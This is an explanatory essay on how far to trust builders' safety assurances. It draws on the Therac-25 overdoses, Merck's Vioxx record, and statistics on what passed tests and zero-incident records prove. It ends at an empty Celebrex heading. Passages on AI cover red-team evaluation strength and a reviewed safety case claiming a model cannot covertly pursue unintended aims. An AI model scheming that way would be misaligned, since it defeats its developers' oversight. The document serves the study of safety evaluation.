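# How reliable are technology builders' own assurances that known risks are handled

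## What a safety assurance claims and how to judge it afterwards

A safety assurance is a statement by a product's builder that a named risk is controlled to an acceptable level. Drug companies give such assurances to regulators and doctors, carmakers to drivers, social networks to parents and legislators, and AI developers to governments and customers. Some appear in public testimony, others only in internal memos used to decide whether a product ships. Outsiders rely on them because the builder knows the design best and holds most of the test data. But the builder also stands to lose money if the risk turns out not to be under control. People have long asked how far to trust these statements in medicine and engineering, and more recently in AI.

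### An assurance taken apart

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. In 1985 eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada had one. On 26 July the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, gave a patient an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. The manufacturer, a state company called Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), investigated and modified the machine, then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the episode from lawsuits and regulators' files.

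The hazard was that the beam could reach the patient at full concentration if a turntable inside the machine was in the wrong position. The turntable moves equipment into the beam's path to spread or filter it, and three small switches report its position to the computer. Engineers had found that one faulty switch could make that report ambiguous. AECL's mitigation, its measure to make the harm less likely, was a method that tolerated any single switch failure, plus a software check on the switches. AECL expressed the residual risk, the danger that remains after the mitigation, only as a ratio, so a hospital that did not know the old hazard rate could not work out the new one.

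AECL had less evidence than readers might assume from the number, and it never reproduced the fault. Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch were "inconclusive", and in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the company admitted that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". AECL was the manufacturer and had machines in use, and its audience included hospital staff who had to decide whether to keep treating patients.

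The hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modification in September 1985, and its machine overdosed a patient in December. Two more overdoses followed in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986, and a software fault was found after the second. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL cited the improvement of five orders of magnitude as a reason why a later burn could not have come from its machine, although the calculation covered only the switches and left out software.

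Outsiders need to know an assurance's scope to check it, and often it is not spelled out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers assessed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers praised the argument as unusually explicit, but they could not establish whether it had informed a decision to deploy, whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or which Google staff would use the model. They also found no definition of severe harm, so they supplied one: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They wanted to know how long the claim would stay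 valid, because the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities and Google DeepMind was working to improve some of them.

### True, justified, both or neither

Whether an assurance proved true is a separate question from whether the speaker was justified in giving it. Justification depends on the evidence available when the assurance was given, including evidence the speaker could have obtained with reasonable effort. People tend to confuse the two questions after an accident, and also after a long period without one.

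AECL's claim about the switches was false as an assurance about overdoses. It was also unjustified, because the company had not established the cause and people outside it kept calling for an independent check on the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended one in September 1985, the Canadian radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986. AECL did not install one at that time.

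A safety assurance can turn out to be right by luck, even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had related software faults that nobody recognised until after the Therac-25 accidents. The faults injured no one because the Therac-20 still had hardware interlocks, physical devices that block the beam whatever the computer does. Anyone who had vouched for the machine because they trusted its software would have been right that it wouldn't injure patients, even though the software was faulty.

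A company can also do nothing wrong and still give a false assurance through bad luck. Suppose a drug company follows 100 patients for a year, sees no serious reactions, and states that the yearly rate is no higher than 3%. A guideline from ICH, the body that harmonises drug rules across countries, accepts that inference as reasonable. If the true rate is 4%, the statement is false, but a group of 100 patients would still have no serious reactions about 1.7% of the time (0.96^100).

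One assurance about the Therac-25 may have been both true and justified. In 1987 AECL announced a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner point out that this protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, so it could work even if AECL had misdiagnosed the earlier accidents. Their list of known overdoses, published six years later, ends in January 1987, before the change.

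A speaker who is right only by luck lacks what *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) calls sensitivity and safety. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it were it false, and safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely. AECL's assurance fails the sensitivity test because the company's calculation left out software, and so would have given the same result even if software had been the real cause of the Hamilton overdose.

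### Overconfidence and deception

A false assurance may be an honest mistake. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of evidence on expert judgements of risk, explain overconfidence with a jar of marbles. An estimator says there is a 90% chance that the jar holds between 240 and 260 marbles. The estimator is well calibrated if such statements prove right about 90% of the time, and overconfident if they prove right less often. Because calibration is measured over many statements, one failed assurance does not establish overconfidence unless the speaker claimed certainty or the evidence plainly could not justify the speaker's confidence.

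Deception requires that the speaker did not believe what they were telling others. The most useful evidence is dated, such as an internal test report, a complaint with a record of who received it, or an email in which an engineer contradicts a press release issued the following week. It also helps to compare what a company told the public with what it told its own staff, and to check whether it acted as if it believed its own assurance.

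AECL's letters show how hard it can be to judge an assurance afterwards. In February 1986 the company told the Yakima hospital that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. The first claim looks sincere, because AECL's engineers had given much the same answer in June 1985 to a hospital physicist in Marietta, Georgia, who asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. The second is harder to excuse. AECL had known about the Hamilton injury since July 1985, and had sent an engineer there and recalled machines in response. Accounts conflict on when AECL learned of the Marietta injury. Its quality assurance manager told the FDA that the company first heard of it through a lawsuit in March 1986, but a physicist in Tyler, relying on his Marietta colleague, dated AECL's official notification to November 1985.

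FDA investigators offered a more mundane explanation for part of this: AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. An employee who hasn't been told the facts can write a false statement in good faith. It seems more plausible that the letter's author hadn't been told about Marietta than about Hamilton, but the published record does not settle what the author knew. The letter misled the hospital in Yakima either way. The difference between concealment and honest error matters more for the remedy, because better testing won't stop a company from concealing its results, and penalties for lying do little when a company believes the results it reports.

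### What a passed test is worth

Most assurances rest on a test that the product passed. The more differently a safe product and an unsafe one would score on that test, the stronger the evidence it provides. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, expresses this relationship exactly.

Take someone who is 80% sure that a safety control works. Working controls pass a certain test 95% of the time, but controls that do not work pass it 85% of the time. The control passes. The new probability that it works is the share of all passes that come from working controls:

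(0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.93 ≈ 82%

The test has raised the probability that the control works by two percentage points. Now suppose failing controls pass only 10% of the time. The second term in the denominator shrinks from 0.17 to 0.02, and the probability rises to 0.76 / 0.78, or about 97%. Working controls pass equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often failing controls pass.

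| Pass rate of working controls | Pass rate of failing controls | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 82% | 57% |
| 95% | 10% | 97% | 18% |

An 80% belief that a control works means odds of 4 to 1. Each pass multiplies those odds by the ratio of a working control's pass rate to a broken one's, which is 1.12 for the weak test and 9.5 for the sharp one. About twenty passes of the weak test therefore equal one pass of the sharp test, provided the passes are independent. If a broken control passes for the same reason every time, repeating the test adds no evidence after the first pass.

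Builders rarely report how often broken products pass their tests, and sometimes nobody has measured it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a way to measure it for red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. The evaluator first runs the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and counts how often it brings that capability out. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish the resulting rate. The evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure succeeds against an acceptable model. In Kaur's illustration, if an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign is strong evidence of safety, multiplying the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models,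 one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A high rate of successful attacks is therefore little evidence of a test's worth until someone measures the rate against both kinds of model.

Sampling too few answers per prompt is a common cause of weak safety tests. In one experiment in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers took three answers from each language model to each risky prompt, to imitate standard benchmark practice. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, all three answers were harmless. But a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten will produce three harmless answers 73% of the time, so this design cannot distinguish a robust model from one that fails occasionally.

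### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The most common evidence behind an assurance is perhaps that no serious events have occurred. Statisticians have a shortcut for weighing this evidence, called the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. If an event occurs in each trial independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n.

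ICH's figure of 3% for 100 patients comes from the formula. The guideline expects about 1,500 people to have taken a new drug, many of them briefly. If none of the 1,500 had a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If a million people then took the drug, up to 2,000 of them could suffer the reaction without contradicting the trials. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used the same calculation in planning a study of an inhaled painkiller. Finding no liver injuries among 1,250 patients would have ruled out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such injuries were expected in that population whatever the cause, so the study added a comparison group of patients on other treatment.

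The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the actual rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that regulators' use of the rule to label side effects can make an unobserved reaction look more frequent than it is. The bound is also only as reliable as the trial's search for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who read that "the drug was safe" to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. The bound also has to be calculated from the patients the claim covers. If 100 of the 1,500 patients were elderly, the bound for elderly patients is still 3%.

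The assumption that tests are independent also causes problems, especially in software. If 520 independent test prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. But Kaur points out that such prompts usually come in families of near-paraphrases. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation within each family, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. A clean result on test prompts also places no limit on harm among real users, unless there is reason to think that the test prompts resemble real use.

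A safety test that finds no harm is still evidence that a model is safe, but the evidence is weaker when the harm is rarer. Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that misbehaves half as often. If the unsafe model would misbehave on 1% of prompts, finding no harm in 520 independent prompts raises the odds that the tested model is the acceptable one more than tenfold. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result raises those odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

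AECL's numbers look strange by this standard. In a 1983 safety analysis, the company put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a justification. Its quality assurance manager once told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had been trouble-free, the rule of three would only support a claim that the failure rate was no worse than about one in 900 hours.

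### Probative blindness and the judgement of experts

Applying Bayes' rule to the weak test above would raise a person's confidence by only two points, but people seldom do the calculation. They see a pass and feel reassured. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes probative blindness as safety work that raises confidence although it could not have revealed the problem, and finds it both in the history of accidents and in daily safety practice. Safety engineers were using the term some years earlier. In a mailing list post, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, Bishop (2014) suggested that it could well apply to the fire. He described it as ignoring contrary evidence or not looking for it, which is a slightly different fault, since people can look hard and honestly for a problem using a test that cannot detect it.

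AECL's 1983 analysis fits the definition closely. It was a fault tree, a diagram that traces a bad outcome back to the failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis, so even a lethal software bug could not have changed the result. This kind of confidence spread to operators. One who was involved in an overdose testified that her training had led her to believe so many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years later, Leveson writes that many hardware engineers and some software engineers still place great confidence in software, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

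When builders can't test something, they rely on expert judgement. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander ask when that judgement deserves extra weight, and conclude that it does in fewer cases than most companies would like. Experts might forecast better than other people because they have private information, understand the causes at work, or are good at forecasting in general.

Private information helps little with major accidents, because they happen too rarely to provide many comparable cases. Insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at judging mortality risks of a kind they dealt with at work. Experts lose this advantage when they predict future events, giving narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. They also get almost no feedback, so they do not improve with experience. Tournaments on political events have shown that some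 people forecast unusually well, but only a track record can identify them, and nobody has a track record of forecasting rare disasters.

Experts' remaining advantage is their knowledge of causes. A civil engineer who calculates that a bridge will not hold a given load should be believed, because the calculation applies a few well-understood physical laws to a structure the engineer can inspect. Rae and Alexander put fire modelling and short-term weather forecasting in the same class. This advantage shrinks as the question gets broader and it becomes unclear what the model should include. AECL's engineers were probably good judges of whether a switch code could tolerate one broken switch, but their training helped them much less in judging whether a patient would ever again receive an overdose. Combining several experts' judgments helps, and a simple average is enough. More elaborate methods,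 such as fuzzy algorithms or neural networks, make the result look more scientific, but Rae and Alexander found no evidence that they improve accuracy.

Some scholars object that nobody can score risk estimates. They argue that people know risk only through their own constructed experience of it, and that a risk assessment is a cultural artefact that documents a decision, so calling it inaccurate is a category mistake. Rae and Alexander reply that an assessment should be judged by how its makers use it, a principle they call pragmatic validity. Accuracy doesn't matter if the makers only want to explain how they reached a decision, but if they use the estimate to decide whether a danger needs further treatment, they are treating risk as real, and the estimate has to describe it well. A builder's assurance is nearly always of the second kind, because the builder wants the listener to keep flying,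 driving or prescribing.

This answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. No one will ever observe enough operation to check a claimed failure rate of one in 100 billion. Rae and Alexander concede this, and say that an expert who quotes a probability in such cases is in practice endorsing the design and the process behind it. A later judge can still ask whether that endorsement had good grounds, but scoring assurances as forecasts requires many of them, preferably about events common enough to count.

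### Reading the record afterwards

Failed assurances dominate the literature because an assurance that holds produces no lawsuit and usually no inquiry. A collection of disasters can therefore show how assurances fail, but not how often. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) argues that safety science should mainly study ordinary work rather than accidents. Matched cases are also more informative than disasters alone. For example, the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex came under the same suspicion but had different outcomes.

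Failures also go unreported, so some assurances that seem to have held may in fact have failed. Leveson and Turner cite a US government finding that the FDA hears of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occur with medical devices in hospitals. The agency apparently did not learn of the Marietta overdose until after the accidents in Tyler.

When a case reaches court, the surviving documents are those that one side wanted and the other had to hand over. Each side chooses documents that support its own argument, and a settlement can end the gathering of evidence early. Lawyers in one Therac-25 suit tried to question the programmer who wrote the software, but the parties settled first, and Leveson and Turner could learn nothing about his background. They warn that they had no guarantee their documents were correct, and that they had to infer most of what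 they knew about AECL's development and management from correspondence and other indirect sources.

Hindsight distorts judgments of past assurances. *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015), a column by the risk communication writer Peter Sandman, considers why safety professionals read a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a warning, while most other people take it as a sign that the risk is low. Sandman's hypothesis is that people see a narrow escape if they already know that the practice often ends in accidents, and otherwise see just another time that nothing happened. Sociologists call the gradual shift toward the second reading the normalization of deviance. After a disaster, everyone knows the danger and reads the earlier near misses as warnings.

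In hindsight, the Therac-25's error messages look like warnings. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions, which staff put down to underdoses. Operators cleared such faults by pressing a single key and carried on. In Hamilton, when the display showed a fault and "no dose", the operator kept pressing the key until the machine shut itself down.

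## Vioxx and Celebrex, two painkillers under the same suspicion

Vioxx and Celebrex both went on sale in the United States in 1999 as arthritis painkillers that would be easier on the stomach than older drugs. Merck made Vioxx (rofecoxib). Celebrex (celecoxib) came from G.D. Searle and later became a Pfizer product. The two drugs work in the same way, and researchers suspected both of causing heart attacks for the same reason. Both companies assured doctors that their drug was safe for the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after one of its own trials showed the harm. Celebrex stayed on the market, and a much larger trial later found that moderate doses were no worse for the heart than two older painkillers.

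### Why the drugs might cause clots

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so chemists looked for drugs that would block only COX-2. Both enzymes also affect clotting. Platelets, the blood cells that seal a wound, use COX-1 to make a substance that causes them to clump together. COX-2 seemed to help blood vessels make prostacyclin, which stops the clumping. A drug that blocked only COX-2 might therefore weaken the body's protection against clots without slowing the process that forms them. A clot in an artery of the heart or brain can cause a heart attack or a stroke.

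Early studies found that both Vioxx and Celebrex lowered the traces of prostacyclin in urine. According to *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, this raised concern about the drugs' effects on the heart before any clinical data existed, although researchers still do not fully understand how COX-2 protects it.

Merck's scientists had the same concern before launch. According to Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist who testified to the US Senate after the withdrawal, the concern dated to November 1996, when they predicted more heart disease among patients on Vioxx than among patients on an aspirin-like drug. That could happen even if Vioxx did no harm to the heart, as long as the other drug protected it, as aspirin does. By April 1998 they also knew of the prostacyclin evidence, which suggested that Vioxx itself might cause heart attacks.

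*How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes emails from February 1997 in which Merck staff discussed a large trial. Briggs Morrison, a Merck executive, warned that barring trial patients from taking aspirin would produce more clots and "kill the drug". Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist, suggested excluding people with heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". Berman's article is openly hostile to Merck, but the emails come from a public archive of litigation documents. Researchers often exclude high-risk patients to protect them, but Reicin's stated reason was the effect on the results. A trial designed that way is weaker evidence about heart risk.

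The trials that Merck ran before approval were too small to show whether Vioxx raised cardiovascular risk. They included 5,771 patients, of whom only 272 took the highest dose, 50 mg a day, for six months or more. At the heart attack rate among Vioxx patients in a later trial, a group of 272 people taking the drug for six months would have one heart attack on average, and more than a third of such groups would have none. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a cardiovascular event, against 1 of 412 on placebo. The FDA's medical officer noticed the difference and wrote that only a larger database could show whether the drug raised the risk. The agency approved Vioxx in May 1999.

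### The VIGOR trial and the naproxen explanation

The larger database came from VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), a trial that Merck designed to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Investigators randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either naproxen or 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for osteoarthritis. They followed the patients for about eight months on average. The trial excluded people who were taking aspirin or had recently had heart trouble.

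Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, as Merck had hoped. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious stomach and gut events per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 on naproxen. But heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx. Psaty estimated that giving 1,000 such patients Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year would lead to about 24 fewer gut events, 8 of them severe, and 6 more heart attacks.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck decided that naproxen prevented them. It had grounds for this, since naproxen does hinder platelets and Merck's scientists had predicted a difference of this kind in 1996, before the trial. But the difference was so large that naproxen's protection was hard to accept as the explanation.

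The Vioxx and naproxen groups each had about 2,700 patient-years of treatment. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. If Vioxx had no effect on heart attacks, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20, or 80%. Aspirin prevents far fewer. Merck's scientists had assumed in 1996 that it prevented 25% to 30%, and a review of aspirin trials that Berman cites put the figure at 30%. If naproxen had worked as well as aspirin, 14 or 15 patients taking it would have had heart attacks.

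Chance could have exaggerated a real but smaller benefit from naproxen, because the trial had only 24 heart attacks. If Vioxx was harmless and naproxen prevented 30% of heart attacks, each heart attack in the trial had a 41% chance of occurring in the naproxen group (0.7 / 1.7), and the chance of four or fewer of the 24 occurring there was about 1 in 100. The 30% figure looks generous, because *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), a review of the trials and of studies of naproxen users, put the benefit at about 14%. With that figure, the chance falls to about 1 in 400.

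Readers of the published trial could not do this calculation. The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed the results in November 2000 with percentages instead of numbers of heart attacks. The article gave the risk of stomach trouble on Vioxx relative to naproxen but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, so a fivefold increase on Vioxx appeared as a reduction on naproxen.

The VIGOR paper also left out three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx. In December 2005 the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the authors had known about the three by July 2000, more than four months before publication. They also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted. The VIGOR authors replied that the three heart attacks did not change their conclusions.

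The omission mattered more than they acknowledged, because the incomplete data were just compatible with naproxen preventing about as many heart attacks as aspirin does, and the complete data were not. With 17 heart attacks against 4, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk starts at 1.39. At that lower limit, naproxen would need to prevent only 28% of heart attacks to explain the difference, which is close to aspirin's effect. With all 20 heart attacks included, the interval starts at 1.68, and naproxen would need to prevent 40%.

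The journal shares some of the blame. Berman points out that its editors could have asked for the actual numbers before publication, and that the FDA had made the three missing heart attacks public in 2001. The editors said they had assumed until November 2005 that the heart attacks had happened too late for the paper to include.

### What Merck told doctors and what its scientists wrote

On 9 March 2000 Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck's research laboratories, emailed colleagues about the VIGOR results. He wrote that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the effect was "mechanism based as we worried it was". Later that month Merck announced that patients on naproxen had suffered fewer heart attacks and strokes than those on Vioxx. Reicin looked for research to support the idea that naproxen protected the heart and found only one relevant study, of a different painkiller.

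Doctors soon began asking Merck's sales representatives whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) describes the answers the company told more than 3,000 representatives to give. Henry Waxman was a Democratic congressman writing for his party's members of a House committee, but he worked from over 20,000 pages that Merck had supplied.

In April 2000 Merck issued a folded pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card. It showed patients on Vioxx dying of heart attacks and strokes at one-eighth the rate of patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs, and dying of any cause at one-eleventh the rate. The figures came from pooled trials that Merck had run before approval, mostly of people taking lower doses for shorter periods. The card left out VIGOR, the numbers of deaths and any test of statistical significance. It also gave the cardiovascular death rate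 on placebo as zero, so by the card's own figures Vioxx looked safe only in comparison with the other anti-inflammatory drugs. An FDA reviewer later told Waxman's staff that the relevance of these trials to heart safety was "nonexistent".

On 31 January 2001 Scolnick wrote to Merck's chief executive that it was impossible to prove that naproxen's benefit explained all of the difference. Eight days later, Reicin told an FDA advisory committee that Vioxx and placebo had similar cardiovascular risk. The committee concluded that doctors should know about the excess of cardiovascular events in VIGOR. The next day Merck told its representatives, in capital letters, not to start discussions about the committee or the trial. If a doctor asked, they were to say they could not discuss the study because it was not on the drug's label, and to bring out the Cardiovascular Card. Waxman notes that federal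 rules did allow them to discuss safety evidence missing from a label.

In May 2001 the *New York Times* questioned the safety of Vioxx, and Merck issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx". In September the FDA called that claim "simply incomprehensible" given the results of the VIGOR trial. Inside Merck, Morrison had written in August that the company was fitting the data to a hypothesis, and called this "wishful thinking".

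The FDA then spent months negotiating a new label with Merck. The FDA proposed a warning that included the fivefold difference in heart attacks. The April 2002 label instead listed the risk under "precautions", a less prominent heading, and included a statement that the significance of the findings was unknown. Merck taught its representatives to quote that statement. Merck also wanted the label to include the data behind the Cardiovascular Card, but the FDA rejected them as too uninformative.

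These documents do not establish that Merck's managers believed Vioxx caused heart attacks. Scolnick's first email suggests that he did, but by January 2001 he was objecting that the naproxen explanation could not be proved, and he could have said that while still thinking it likely. The sales instructions are harder to excuse, because they were misleading whichever explanation was right. A doctor choosing between the two painkillers needed to know that patients on one had five times as many heart attacks as patients on the other. The FDA's cardiovascular reviewer made the same point in 2001, writing that naproxen would be the preferred drug for the heart regardless of the mechanism.

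### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck had trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not affect the result. Two of them tested whether 25 mg a day could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. They showed no increase in cardiovascular events, so Merck persuaded the FDA to mention them on the 2002 label. These trials were the best evidence for the naproxen explanation.

But on 8 April 2001, six weeks before the press release about favourable cardiovascular safety, a Merck statistician reported in a memo that 34 of the 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx in the same trials had died, compared with 12 of the 1,078 assigned to placebo. After adjustment for age and sex, the death rate on Vioxx was about three times the rate on placebo (hazard ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). Psaty and Kronmal found the memo among documents from a lawsuit (*Reporting Mortality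 Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, 2008).

The statistician had used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in their assigned group, even after they stop taking the drug. In July 2001 Merck sent the FDA a report that counted mainly deaths during treatment or shortly afterwards. It listed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and Merck concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk. Counting only deaths during treatment can be more sensitive if a drug harms people only while they are taking it. But it misses the later deaths of patients who stop because the drug is making them ill. The plan for these trials had called for intention-to-treat analysis of safety.

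The FDA still noticed an excess of deaths, and in December 2001 it asked whether the boards overseeing the research knew about them and had considered the ethics of continuing the trial still under way. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It had not told the ethics boards at the trial sites because it did not think there was a safety issue. The trial had no independent monitoring board. It continued until 2003, and during the additional follow-up another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. Merck sent the FDA the intention-to-treat data that year, without detailed analysis or comment.

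Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, which is a reason for caution about his and Psaty's interpretation, but the figure of 34 deaths against 12 came from Merck's own statistician. Merck could fairly argue that the deaths had many causes, and that a drug suspected of causing clots should mainly increase deaths from heart attacks and strokes. In Kronmal's later analysis of the full data, deaths from heart disease did have the largest relative increase, 21 against 6, but other non-cancer deaths also doubled.

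### The APPROVe trial and the withdrawal

In 2000 Merck began another placebo-controlled trial, APPROVe, to test whether Vioxx would stop growths called polyps from returning in the large bowel. Nearly 2,600 people took part, and half of them took 25 mg of Vioxx a day. In September 2004 the trial's independent monitoring board recommended stopping it. There were 1.08 heart attacks and strokes per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.48 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September. More than 2 million people were taking it at the time, and pharmacies in the United States had filled over 100 million prescriptions.

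Cardiovascular risk in the Vioxx and placebo groups had seemed to diverge only after 18 months, and Merck argued that shorter use was safe. The trial's final report, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), gives that argument little support. After longer follow-up, 59 people assigned to Vioxx and 34 assigned to placebo had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or a death from certain causes, mainly cardiovascular. The hazard ratio was 1.79 and did not change substantially over time, which fits a risk that began early.

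### How soon the harm could have been found

The harm from Vioxx may have been detectable before 2004, when the APPROVe trial convinced nearly everyone of it. In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled the patient records from all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of the drug, which had enrolled 20,152 people. They calculated the combined risk of death or a clot-related cardiovascular event as it would have appeared at four dates.

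| Data available by | Risk on Vioxx relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

Naproxen cannot explain these figures, because the drug was always compared with a placebo. The result reached the usual threshold of statistical significance in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. That date should not carry too much weight, because checking accumulating data repeatedly makes it more likely that a result will cross the threshold by chance. But Merck was claiming that the drug was safe for the heart, and its own trials could not support that claim at any of the four dates. In December 2000, they could not rule out a fivefold increase in risk.

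In *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Hines and colleagues, 2007), Ross and his co-authors disclosed that they had taken part in litigation on the other side, at the request of plaintiffs. Researchers with other data had already reached a similar conclusion. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, published within months of the withdrawal, found that by the end of 2000 heart attacks were 2.3 times as common on Vioxx as on the comparison treatments. It found little sign that the increase depended on whether Vioxx was compared with naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo, but that comparison was weak because it rested on 52 heart attacks, more than 20 of them from VIGOR.

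Ordinary medical records might also have revealed the problem. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, studied British general practice records from 1999 to 2004. They matched 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure with 10,745 other Vioxx users of similar age and sex at the same practices. Current users had an 18% higher risk of these events than people who had stopped at least six months earlier, and the difference became statistically significant after three years of sales.

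Their other method, a case-crossover design, tested whether each patient was more likely to be taking Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. Because this compares patients with themselves, lifelong differences between them, such as inherited risk, cancel out. Over the whole period, this method estimated an 83% higher risk. It detected a signal after two years, by May 2001, when the estimated increase was almost fourfold.

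Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn that growing use of a drug inflates case-crossover estimates, because patients are more likely to be taking it in later periods whether or not it harms them. This probably affected the two-year figure most, since Vioxx was new and its use was rising. The records also miss aspirin and painkillers bought without a prescription, and may undercount heart failure. The researchers tested the method on only one drug, already known to be harmful, so the study does not show how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless drug.

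### Merck's defence

Merck has consistently denied acting improperly. Writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) called any such suggestion "simply false" and described its marketing as balanced and accurate. The sales bulletins contradict his description of the marketing, but Merck has a better case on research. It announced VIGOR's results within weeks of learning them, and the FDA knew of the three missing heart attacks by 2001. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) also lists a standard procedure for having experts review suspected cardiovascular events, and such reviews made the heart attack counts in VIGOR more reliable.

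The trial that exposed the harm was also Merck's. A company convinced that its drug caused heart attacks would have had little reason to keep testing it against a placebo for years, with an independent board watching for them. This suggests at least some of Merck's leaders believed the drug was safe. But Merck ran the trial, APPROVe, to find a new use for Vioxx, and the evidence of heart risk was a by-product. In 2000 the company had considered a trial designed to measure that risk. According to internal documents reported by the *New York Times* and quoted by Berman, it saw no "compelling marketing need" and feared that such a trial would suggest a lack of confidence in the drug.

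Merck's board hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to review senior managers' conduct. His report, released in 2006, concluded that they had acted with integrity. Few outsiders had Martin's access to Merck's staff and files, but Merck was paying for the review. His conclusion was also more about the managers' honesty than about how strong their evidence was for what Merck told doctors.

Nearly 30,000 people had brought claims over Vioxx by early 2007, and Merck promised to fight each case. That November it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of them, without admitting fault.

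### Celebrex and the PRECISION trial

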